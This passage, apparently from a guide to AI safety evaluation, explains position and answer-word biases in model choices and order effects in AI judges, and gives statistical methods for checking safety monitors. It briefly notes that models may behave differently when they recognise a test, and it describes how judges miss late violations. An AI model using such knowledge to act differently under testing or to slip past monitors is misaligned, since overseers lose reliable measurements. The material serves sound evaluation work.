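The answer words themselves can bias a model's choice, apart from their order. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that older models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B labels with yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

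Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the pull towards a particular word from the pull towards a particular position in ten frontier models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it, with either "yes" or "no" listed first. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last.

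GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the same test, with a total of 0.08. Huang then replaced yes and no with neutral letters and varied their order and meaning. Luna showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, so it tended to agree both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. In a yes/no question, the word "yes" always carries the affirmative meaning, so a pull away from the word can hide a pull towards the meaning, even when the printed order is varied.

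In a safety-knowledge test, an evaluator can check whether accuracy changes when the correct option moves. This check would reveal the flaw in a benchmark like the TruthfulQA questions described earlier, where the correct answer always came first. A test of values has no correct answer to track, so the evaluator has to estimate the preference and the position effect together.

### A simple model of preference and position

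The simplest model has two quantities. The preference *d* measures how strongly the model favours option X over option Y, and the bias *b* measures how strongly it favours whichever option comes first. Both are on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and 50% becomes zero. Then:

chance of choosing X when X comes first = logistic(*d* + *b*)

chance of choosing X when X comes second = logistic(*d* − *b*)

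Here logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which converts log-odds to a probability. *DIAL* (2026) uses the same model for AI judges and traces this way of writing an order effect to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

Suppose a model chooses X 80% of the time when X comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum gives *d*, the preference for X, as about 0.49, and half their difference gives *b*, the bias towards the first position, as about 0.90. With no position bias, the model would choose X with probability logistic(0.49), or about 62%, compared with 60% from averaging the two rates.

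That difference is small, but it grows when one of the rates is close to 0% or 100%:

| X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Plain average | *d* | *b* | Order-corrected preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 62% |
| 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 2.50 | 2.09 | 92% |
| 97% | 8% | 52.5% | 0.52 | 2.96 | 63% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Unknown | Very large | Unknown |

If a product shows the options in random order, the plain average predicts how often the model will choose X, which is 60% of the time in the first case. The corrected figure is the better estimate of the preference itself.

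*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives an example of how position can dilute a preference. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions, it picked the ones it had written in 63% of all trials, but in 83% when counting only items where it made the same choice in both orders. The higher figure probably overstates the preference, because excluding items where the choice changed with the order also excludes the close calls.

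A single pair of options gives the model two rates for two unknowns, so the fit is always perfect and can't show whether the model is right. Testing it takes many pairs and an assumption about how *b* varies between them. A constant *b* is often a poor assumption. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model built for fast decisions changed its choice when the order changed in 8.8% of pairs in one political science study and 8.5% in another. It favoured the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean in the other. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4% of the choices, so chance explains few of these flips.

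The measured order effect also depends on how hard the choices are. With *b* fixed at 1, the gap between the two orders is 46 percentage points when *d* is 0 and only 4 points when *d* is 4. A test of easy questions will therefore show little order effect in any model. Huang found this pattern in real answers, which stayed the same in both orders when the model had a clear preference and changed when the options were nearly tied.

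### What it means when a model always picks "A"

In the last row of the table, the model picks whichever option comes first. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that some models express indifference by always picking "A" when they have to choose.

They had 23 models compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They usually asked each question ten times in each order and pooled the answers. A model that always picked "A" therefore counted as split 50–50. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ and predicts:

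chance of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If this formula predicts a model's choices well, the choices are roughly consistent with one ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues give two reasons to think that a model whose answer depends on the order of the options is indifferent between them. First, the utility models predicted new choices markedly better when the data combined both orders. Second, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it chose the money in either order, and at $1,000 it chose the car.

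The rival explanation is that an option's position determines the model's choice when the model has no stable answer or only a weak preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly conclude in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models largely construct such answers in response to the format of the question.

Better prediction doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The utility formula has no term for position, so any position effect left in the data counts as error. Combining the orders reduces that error whatever its cause. The fit would therefore improve even if position were overriding weak preferences, but the fitted preferences would be too close to neutral. In the third row of the table, for instance, a preference of 63% would enter the data as 52.5%.

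A good fit also doesn't prove that the choices come from a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predicted models' choices better than one, after controlling for order, wording and labels.

The money example is stronger evidence, because it shows that GPT-4o responds to content when the difference is large enough. But it doesn't show that $3,000 and a car are worth the same to GPT-4o. If position can override weak preferences, the model would pick "A" in both orders even if it slightly preferred the money or the car.

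Swapping the order of the options can't settle whether a model with a strong position bias also prefers one of them. With a bias of 8 towards the first option on the log-odds scale, a model with no preference would choose X 99.97% of the time when it came first and 0.03% when it came second. If the model also had a preference of 1 for X, enough to choose it 73% of the time without bias, the rates would be 99.99% and 0.09%. Ten answers in each order would almost certainly look identical for the two models.

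The distinction matters when the options concern safety, such as preserving an AI system or preventing harm to a person. Recording a weak preference for the AI system as indifference would hide the problem. If the model has no stable answer, recording indifference would suggest a settled view when the answer could easily change with the next wording. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a related point about people, whose forced choices look the same whether the comparison was clear, posed a hard moral conflict or was too trivial to matter.

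Research on human perception shows how to compare such explanations. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* tested two models of biased choices, one in which people guess in a biased way only when undecided, and one in which the bias shifts the point at which they switch from one answer to the other. The second model fitted better in nearly all of the 19 groups of data with a clear bias. This is weak evidence about language models, but researchers could run the same comparison on those models' choices.

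### Tests that could separate the explanations

Three changes to the test would give the explanations different predictions:

| Why the model always picks "A" | With a tie option | With graded differences | With each option rated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is indifferent | Picks the tie in both orders | A small improvement to either option ends the pattern | Equal ratings in every wording |
| It has no stable answer | Picks "depends", or changes with the wording | Switches at different points in different wordings | Ratings vary with the wording |
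| Position overrides a weak preference | May pick the tie or the preferred option | The pattern persists over a range of differences | A small but stable difference |

Khan and colleagues repeated a comparison from *Utility Engineering* in which GPT-4o had seemed to value human lives differently by country. They tested every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without that option, its answers again produced a ranking of countries.

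The ranking on the four-point scale suggests that GPT-4o has weak preferences that it doesn't report when it can choose neutrality. If the model were indifferent and only favoured one position, averaging the two orders would have given every country the same score. Its neutral answers appear to support the indifference reading, but they may be partly a trained response, since "no preference" is the expected thing to say about whose lives matter more.

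*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced-choice test would have turned all of those answers into apparent preferences.

Leaving out neutral answers also made stated values better predictors of forced choices in realistic dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models made so few choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A tie option can therefore remove noise but also leave too little data for a ranking.

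These high rates of neutrality don't settle the dispute, because they combine "Equal Preference", which suggests indifference, with "Depends", which suggests that the question is missing something. They also don't show whether models choose a neutral option on the same pairs where their answers flip under forced choice. An evaluator can check this by running every pair in both formats.

The rate also depends on the kind of answer requested in the prompt. When Huang gave models moral dilemmas without listing possible answers and asked them to decide in their own words, 97.5% of the replies committed to one side.

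Scoring needs some care once ties are possible. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a study of AI judges, sorts pairs into four outcomes that also work here. In this invented example, 100 pairs each appear in both orders:

| Outcome | Pairs (invented) |
|---|---|
| Same option wins in both orders | 50 |
| Tie in both orders | 25 |
| Tie in one order, a choice in the other | 15 |
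| Same position wins in both orders | 10 |

The order changed the answer in 25% of pairs, but counting only full reversals gives an order effect of 10%. The tie option also has a position in the list, so the evaluator should vary that position too.

The car question has only three amounts. A finer version would raise the amount in small steps and record where GPT-4o starts choosing the money in both orders. Suppose the model picked "A" in both orders at every amount from $2,000 to $8,000. If it were exactly indifferent between the car and each of those amounts, it would also have to be indifferent between $2,000 and $8,000. Someone might still call this rough indifference, but the width of the range would show how large a difference in value an option's position can override.

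Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used 240 choices between hotel rooms that differed in price and six other features. Their statistical model estimates a value for each feature and a separate constant for each position in the list of options. It gave interpretable results for larger language models such as GPT-4o.

Four smaller models often picked the first room regardless of its features, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Indifference probably doesn't explain these choices, because the rooms could differ in price by a factor of two as well as in view and cancellation terms. Leaving the models out was reasonable for estimating prices, but it means the remaining results can't show how common coherent preferences are.

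If a model rates each option separately, without seeing the others, their order can't affect its answer. Huang and colleagues used this method to study when order matters for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B in choosing among 20 categories for a text. When shuffling the categories changed a model's answer, at least one of the two answers was among the three categories the model rated highest in about 90% of cases or more.

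That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because Qwen's top three options usually held nearly all the probability. Shuffling changed over a third of Qwen's answers when its separate ratings gave the top option less than 80% of the probability, but only 7% when they gave it at least 99.9%. When Qwen saw the full list, its average confidence in its answer was at least 93% in every certainty group, so high confidence did not rule out an order effect.

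These questions had correct answers, so the results concern uncertainty about which answer is right, not indifference between values. They fit the view that order matters most when the model barely favours one option over another, though position sometimes changed the answer even when the model was almost certain in its separate ratings.

The same study used separate ratings to reduce order effects. It kept a short list of the highest-rated options and compared them in every rotation, starting from an order set by the ratings. On MMLU-Pro, this reduced GPT-6 Luna's flip rate from 27.7% to zero. Averaging over rotations of the full list left the flip rate at 15.0%, because the original order still determines which rotations the model receives. Accuracy was almost the same with the two methods, at 64.6% and 64.8%.

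For moral dilemmas, Huang had models rate each course of action on several scales and in several wordings. A model's position on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, on a scale from −1 to 1, while biases in the yes/no format reached 0.9. This is good evidence that these models had stable answers, at least for 20 familiar dilemmas. The yes/no answers split most when the ratings were nearly balanced, so a better explanation for those splits is a weak preference that the format can override. That finding covers answer words as well as position, so it doesn't show that a weak preference lies behind every "always A" response.

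Rating options separately can also change the preference being measured. Khan and colleagues had models assess pairs of cover letters written to reflect contrasting cultural values, either side by side or one at a time. The two methods gave clearly different results for three of the six cultural contrasts. Side-by-side ratings tended to be more extreme, so a disagreement between the methods isn't always an order effect.

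### Order checks in a sycophancy study

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested order effects as part of a study of 11 frontier models. They replayed conversations in which a model had judged an action and the user then disagreed. The model had to answer again in a free reply ending with a verdict, as yes or no, or by choosing a letter. They varied the order of the answers in all three formats, which produced these checks:

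| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the options in the original question | Clear effect in 5 of 60 comparisons, at most 8.5 pp |
| Use a different order in the original and final questions | Clear effect in 4 of 60, at most 6.4 pp |
| Reverse the options in the final question | Clear effect in 20 of 90, up to 23.3 pp |
| Swap the letters of the two verdicts | No effect |

With 95% intervals, about 3 of 60 comparisons would show a clear effect by chance, so the first two results are close to what we would expect if order made no difference. The third check found 20 effects, but we would expect only four or five by chance. Most of the 20 came from GPT-5 mini.

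GPT-5 mini favoured the last answer by 23.3 percentage points in the yes/no format and by 12.9 points when choosing a letter. In free replies, it favoured the first verdict by 15.8 points. For comparison, a fairly confident opinion from the user moved it by 38.1 points in free replies. Averaging over all the models would have hidden most of this order effect, and a correction estimated in one format would have worsened the results in another.

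The reversal also weakens the indifference reading. GPT-5 mini would have to express indifference by choosing different positions in different formats. That is possible, but a bias that depends on the format is a simpler explanation.

Huang and Zhang averaged over the orders, so these effects largely cancel in their main results. Other sycophancy tests also need to control for other differences, such as whether the user names an alternative answer, which was the problem in SycEval.

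A user's disagreement can change the bias, so measuring it beforehand isn't enough. When the user was certain of the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers shifted by 26.4 percentage points towards the word "no", whichever verdict it stood for. A test that used only the question "was the action wrong?" would have included half of that shift, about 13 points, in its sycophancy score. Evaluators therefore need to ask both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", in both answer orders, with and without the user's objection.

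## Ordering what an AI judge reads

When a judge compares two transcripts, it is also making a forced choice, and the order of the transcripts can affect its verdict. The tested models have already finished their runs, so any change in the verdict comes from the grading. If an evaluator always shows the new model's transcript second, and the judge tends to favour whatever comes second, the new model will look better than the old one even if both behaved equally well.

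Position can also matter when the judge reads only one transcript. It may detect a leaked password at step 3 but miss the same leak at step 150.

### Judging which transcript is real

Menon's August 2026 study of test realism gives an idea of how large order effects can be. Test designers want realistic tests because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. One measure of realism is the realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown a test transcript and a transcript of real use picks the test transcript as more realistic. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test transcript about 50% of the time.

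Menon used Petri to generate ten test transcripts, five for the shutdown scenario described earlier and five for the monitoring one. Ten real transcripts of technical work came from WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared every test transcript with every real one three times in each order, for 5 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 300 comparisons per scenario. Each judge also rated every transcript individually, from 0 (definitely synthetic) to 10 (definitely real).

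| Range over the two scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in win rate when the test transcript comes second | 30 to 43 pp | 7 to 9 pp |
| Win rate averaged over both orders | 28% to 45% | 4.4% to 7% |
| Win rate predicted from the separate ratings | 0% | 0% |

The judges' written reasoning also changed with the order. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one test transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but treated it as genuine research work when it came second.

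Sonnet 4.5 showed the same bias when Menon instead generated the test transcripts by giving the auditor real code and system prompts. Menon left Opus 4.5 out of that comparison because it never chose the test transcript in a pilot, even when that transcript came second, so no position bias could have shown up.

The study was small, with only five test transcripts per scenario, and both judges came from Anthropic. The test transcripts were also longer than the real ones, which may have helped the judges recognise them.

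### What balancing the order leaves behind

In the separate ratings, no test transcript had a higher average than any real one. Based on those averages, test transcripts should never win a comparison, but with Sonnet 4.5 they won up to 45% of them, even after Menon balanced the order.

Averaging over both orders doesn't correct the wrong verdicts caused by position bias. Suppose a judge recognises the test transcript in 64% of pairs and picks whichever transcript comes second in the other 36%. The test transcript then wins 0% of comparisons when it comes first and 36% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives a win rate of 18%, all of it due to position bias.

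To estimate how much position bias matters, we can calculate the win rate when the test transcript comes first by subtracting half the gap between the two orders from the balanced rate. For Opus 4.5, the result is at most about 3.5%, so position bias could explain most of the difference from its separate ratings. For Sonnet 4.5, it is between 6.5% and 30%, so something else must also contribute.

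Chance may partly explain this, because each comparison was a single verdict while each rating was an average of three. Seeing a second transcript also seems to have made the judges less certain, which is rather surprising because the comparison prompt told them that exactly one of the two was real. Menon leaves open which method better reflects the kind of test awareness evaluators care about.

Scores and comparisons disagree in other settings too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 judges score answers separately and compare them in pairs. On safety questions answered by models of very different ability, the two methods agreed 65% of the time when GPT-5-Chat was the judge and 34% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Comparisons need counterbalancing, but even a counterbalanced comparison can't stand in for a score.

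### How the bias varies with the judge and the layout

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The researchers first held the summaries to the same length, because the longer one had been winning about 74% of the time. They then showed each pair in both orders, with the article either before or after the two summaries. These are the flip rates when the judge had to pick a winner:

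| Judge | Article before the summaries | Article after the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% |

In seven of these eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The effect was clearest for DeepSeek. With the article first, it chose the summary in first position in both orders for 52% of pairs, and the one in second position in both orders for 1%. With the article last, those shares were 7% and 26%. An evaluator who tested only one layout could therefore correct for the wrong bias when using the other.

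A safety judge often reads a policy or a list of grading rules along with the transcripts. If the same pattern holds for safety judges, moving the policy from the top of the prompt to the bottom could change which transcript has the advantage. The summary study didn't test this, so evaluators should measure position bias again whenever they change the judge's prompt.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimated a single bias for each judge. They used the preference-and-position model described earlier, with an added option for ties, and negative values mean that the judge favours the second summary. For two equally good summaries, a bias of β makes the odds of choosing the first over the second e^(2β) to 1, which gives the last column here:

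| Judge | Estimated bias β | Chance of choosing the second of two equal summaries, ties aside |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |

DeepSeek's estimate is consistent with no bias. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once.

Haiku looked much steadier in a pilot reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), where it judged two Gemini models' answers to 80 prompts. The same model came out ahead in all ten runs of each order. This shows that any position bias was too small to change the overall winner, but it does not support Ayyagari's conclusion that the result rules out position bias for that pair of models.

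Two differences between the studies could explain the contrast. One of the Gemini models was clearly stronger, while the summaries may often have been close in quality. Zhang and colleagues also told the judges to reply with a single letter, whereas Ayyagari's judges could explain their verdicts. Haiku's bias of −2.35 may therefore reflect the task and the prompt as much as Haiku itself.

Feng and colleagues found better evidence that close comparisons are harder. They measured how often a judge's two verdicts did not match when the answers swapped places. On safety questions, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 10% when the answers came from six models of varying ability and 27% when they all came from one model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 23% to 58%. Some mismatches are due to chance, but the increase matters for a developer comparing two versions of a model, since their answers will often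 be similar.

### Verdicts that change without any reordering

A judge may change its verdict when it reads the same input again. Evaluators often try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each under these conditions. The share of verdicts that differed between two runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5% overall, and about 40% among the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. The cloud service may have reused some stored answers, so the true rates could be higher.

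This means that a flip rate needs a same-order baseline. The researchers behind *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* measured one by repeating identical calls for 50 of their articles, with the article after the summaries:

| Judge | Verdict changes when the order changes | Verdict changes on an identical rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 1.6% | 44.3 pp |
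| GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 12.8% | 35.8 pp |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 23.7% | 14.9% | 8.8 pp |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7% | 4.1% | 28.6 pp |

More than half of GPT-OSS-120b's flips could be random. Its flips also split almost evenly between the two positions in this layout. It chose whichever summary came first both times in 11% of pairs, and whichever came second both times in 12%. Randomness would produce an even split, but a general preference for one position would not.

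The difference in the last column is a useful check, but it isn't the size of the position bias. Suppose a judge picks transcript X with probability *p* when X comes first and *q* when X comes second. Then:

- two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)
- two runs in the same order disagree, on average over the two orders, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

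Subtracting the disagreement rate for identical runs from the rate for opposite orders leaves (*p* − *q*)². If *p* is 70% and *q* is 40%, opposite orders disagree 54% of the time and identical runs 45%. The difference is only 9 points, although moving X changes its chance of winning by 30 points. Evaluators should therefore also report how much the win rate changes with position, as Menon did. Random variation makes that figure less certain but doesn't bias it.

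### Reading only the first token

How an evaluator extracts the verdict can also create flips. The evaluator can let the judge write its full answer and then find the verdict in the text. Another method, which uses less compute, is to compare only how likely the model is to begin its answer with each verdict label, such as "A" or "B", and take the likelier one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that this second method overstates position bias.

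Taking the verdict from the first token of a judge's answer is a problem when the judge would have begun with something else, such as a discussion of the two responses, because the method picks a label anyway. Three small Qwen3 judges would have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult technical questions. Across 924 such cases, swapping the order of the responses changed which one the first-token verdict favoured 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its answer. In 827 of the 829 first-token changes, the method had chosen whichever response came first.

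A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs, so 47.5% suggests that these judges could barely tell which response was better. The first-token method made this uncertainty look like a strong preference for the first response. In one set-up, the largest judge, Qwen3-8B, had an overall flip rate of 73% when its verdict was taken from the first token alone. Letting it write an answer whenever it wouldn't have begun with a verdict lowered the rate to 51%.

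Checking the judge's accuracy would probably not reveal the problem. A judge that always chooses the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. In seven of the ten set-ups, the choice of method changed accuracy by less than one point.

The size of the effect was measured only on Qwen3 judges with up to 8 billion parameters, because the Llama and Phi judges began with a verdict on at least 97% of pairs, which left too few cases to measure. An evaluator who uses first-token verdicts should report how often the judge would have begun with a verdict, measured with the exact prompt used, since changing only the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised that share from 51% to 68% for Qwen3-8B. A judge that begins with a verdict may also go on to reverse it, as the judges tested did in up to 5.5% of cases.

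### Finding harmful text in one long input

Swapping the order of two transcripts can't show whether a judge overlooks parts of each one. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025), which gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked them to give the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists were about 1,500 tokens long, and a quarter of the text was hateful, offensive or toxic. The harmful sentences appeared in the first, middle or last third of the list, or were spread throughout.

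The models generally detected harmful sentences best at the beginning and worst at the end. The exception was Mistral, which did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three datasets.

This is the opposite of the recency effect in Context Rot Evaluation, where models did better on problems at the end. The task may explain the difference. The models had to list the sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that ended its list too early would miss mostly late sentences. The study didn't test this explanation.

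Ghorbanpour and Fraser also kept the number of harmful sentences constant while adding harmless ones. The models then missed more of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless. They still estimated the total amount of harmful text fairly well, so a judge could report a plausible number of violations but point to the wrong steps.

If safety judges behave similarly, an agent's measured violation rate would depend partly on when the agent misbehaves. If a judge misses late violations, an agent that gets worse over a long run would look steadier than it is. Dilution would also distort comparisons between short and long runs, because the same violation would be harder to find among 200 steps than among ten.

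The study is weak evidence about how large these effects are for current judges. The models are old and small, and the sentences were unrelated, whereas a real transcript has a storyline that may help or mislead the judge. The harmful text also filled about three-quarters of whichever third contained it, while an agent may commit only one violation in a whole run. Recognising an insult is also different from recognising that an ordinary-looking email breaks a rule given 100 steps earlier.

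Splitting a transcript into short pieces to avoid position effects can introduce other errors. When Llama 3 read sentences one at a time, it found 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. A judge that reads one step at a time would also miss violations that depend on earlier steps. Evaluators could use the pieces to find suspicious steps, then have a person or a second judge check each one in context.

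### A procedure for checking a judge

1. Run every comparison in both orders and let the judge finish its answer. On a sample of pairs, run each order at least twice to get the same-order baseline.
2. Count a win only when the same transcript wins in both orders. Treat the other pairs as ties and report how many there are, or fit a model with a term for position.
3. Plant known violations at several depths in transcripts that people have checked, and measure how many the judge finds.
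4. Have people label a sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, including some that the judge passed as safe.

Reporting ties separately matters because an average can hide them. Suppose model A's transcript wins in both orders for 30 pairs, model B's wins in both for 20, and the verdict flips for the other 50. Averaging gives A a win rate of 55%, but the three counts show that the judge had no stable verdict on half the pairs.

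Evaluators may also want to let the judge itself declare a tie. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, adding this option alone increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight set-ups, often because the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. The judge was more consistent when it first assessed each summary in writing and then compared the summaries on each of four criteria, with ties allowed. Disagreement was then 44% to 65% lower than with neither the written assessments nor the tie option.

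The drawback was that the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of these comparisons. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show that the remaining verdicts were more accurate. Agreement between the two orders isn't enough to show this, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would always be consistent.

An evaluator who needs to estimate preference can model the position bias and so use the flipped pairs as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model needs a tie option, in addition to both orders, to distinguish close pairs from clear ones. Their version gives each judge the same bias on every pair, which may be a poor assumption, as in forced-choice tests.

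Each planted violation needs a harmless twin at the same depth, such as the same email sent to a colleague instead of an outsider. Later steps must remain consistent with the inserted one, or the judge may notice the contradiction instead of the violation. The results can then correct the rates from the real evaluation:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of planted violations found − false alarm rate)

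| Invented example | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planted violations found | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless twins flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Real runs flagged | 12% | 12% |
| Corrected violation rate | 11% | 17% |

The judge flags the same number of violations in the early and late steps, although the agent commits about 50% more in the late steps. The correction depends on the planted violations being as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, the corrected violation rate will still be too low.

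The human labels help to check this, but a judge could look better or worse depending on whose labels the evaluator uses. Zhang and colleagues predicted how held-out people would judge pairs of summaries. Adding an AI judge's verdicts to the other people's labels raised accuracy in predicting experts from 44% to 65%, but lowered it for crowdworkers from 69% to 42%. Labels for safety violations should therefore come from people who know the rules.

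People aren't perfectly consistent either. When Feng and colleagues showed different annotators the same pair in opposite orders, the verdicts differed for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order. At least two people should therefore label each item in the sample, with the order varied for them too. If they disagree with each other on 15% of items, a judge that disagrees with each of them about as often may be no less reliable than they are.

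## Analysing and reporting placement results

When every request runs at two placements, the evaluator learns the safety rate at each placement and which requests had different results. In an invented example, model A responded to 200 harmful requests twice, once with the request at the start of a document and once at the end.

| Requests (invented) | Safe at the end | Unsafe at the end | Total |
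|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at the start | 120 | 14 | 134 |
| Unsafe at the start | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Model A responded safely to 85% of requests at the end (170 of 200) and 67% at the start (134 of 200), a difference of 18 percentage points. The outcome was the same at both placements for 136 requests, so the difference comes entirely from the other 64. Model A responded safely to 50 of these only at the end and to 14 only at the start, which gives (50 − 14)/200 = 18%.

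### How certain the difference is

The standard error of a paired difference depends mainly on the number of changed outcomes:

√(50 + 14 − (50 − 14)²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.8 pp

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 10.6 to 25.4 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a margin of 8.2 points. Pairing narrows the interval only a little here because the outcomes at the two placements are almost unrelated. If they were independent, we would expect 114 requests to be safe at both placements, and we observed 120.

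McNemar's test checks whether the changes split evenly between the two directions. If placement made no difference, about 32 of the 64 changes would go each way. The test statistic is

(50 − 14)² / (50 + 14) = 20.25,

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value as high as 20.25 would occur by chance about seven times in a million. With fewer than about 25 changes, an exact binomial test is safer.

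The test statistic leaves out the unchanged requests, so readers can't tell from it whether the effect matters. With the same 64 changes among 20,000 requests, it would still be 20.25, but the difference between placements would be only 0.18 percentage points. Reports should therefore give the difference and its interval first, then the test statistic.

### Why the "safe at both" rate needs a baseline

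Model A was safe at both placements for 60% of requests, 25 points below its 85% score with the request at the end. This gap can't be attributed to placement alone because, as with LongSafety, the second run gives the model another chance to fail. A model that responds safely 80% of the time, wherever the request is, will be safe in two independent runs only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), a drop of 16 points even though placement has no effect.

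The evaluator can measure this by running each placement a second time. Suppose the rates at each placement stay the same and the results are:

| Two runs of each request (invented) | Safe in both runs | Outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the end | 78% | 14% |
| Both at the start | 58% | 18% |
| One at each placement | 60% | 32% |

The fair baseline is the average of the two same-placement rates, which is 68%. Changing the placement between runs lowers the "safe at both" rate by 8 points, not 25. The outcome changes for 32% of requests when the placement changes, but for an average of 16% when it doesn't.

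Given the reruns, the 14 requests that were safe only at the start don't show that some requests are safer there. A request with a 90% chance of a safe response at the end and a 70% chance at the start would still be safe only at the start in 7% of pairs (0.7 × 0.1), which matches the 14 out of 200 observed. The evaluator would need to rerun those 14 requests several times to find out whether any of them is more likely to get a safe response at the start.

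The 60% figure is also not a worst-case score, because someone with two attempts could use the start placement both times, which leaves the model safe for 58% of requests. Trying each placement once gives about the same result.

### Whether placement affects two models differently

Suppose model B answers the same 200 requests:

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at both | 120 | 150 |
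| Safe only at the end | 50 | 14 |
| Safe only at the start | 14 | 8 |
| Safe at neither | 16 | 28 |
| Safe at the end | 85% | 82% |
| Safe at the start | 67% | 79% |
| Difference (95% interval) | 18 pp (10.6 to 25.4) | 3 pp (−1.6 to 7.6) |

A significant placement effect on model A but not on model B doesn't by itself show that placement affects the two models differently. For example, two other models could have placement effects of 9 and 6 points, each with a margin of error of 7. Only the 9-point effect would be significant, but the 3-point difference between the effects would have a margin of error of about 10, so it would not be significant.

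The evaluator should directly test the difference between the two effects, called an interaction. For each model, a request scores 1 if the response was safe only with end placement, −1 if it was safe only with start placement and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then subtracts B's score from A's for each request. These differences average 18 − 3 = 15 points, and their spread gives the standard error. If the two models' scores are unrelated, the standard error is about √(3.8² + 2.3²) ≈ 4.5 points. The interval is then 6.3 to 23.7, which excludes zero, so placement does affect these models differently.

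The ranking also seems to reverse, since A leads by 3 points at the end and B leads by 12 at the start. On the same assumption, the margins of error on these leads are about 7 and 9 points, so B's lead is clear but A's could easily be chance. The data show that the gap between the models depends on placement, but not that A is safer in any position.

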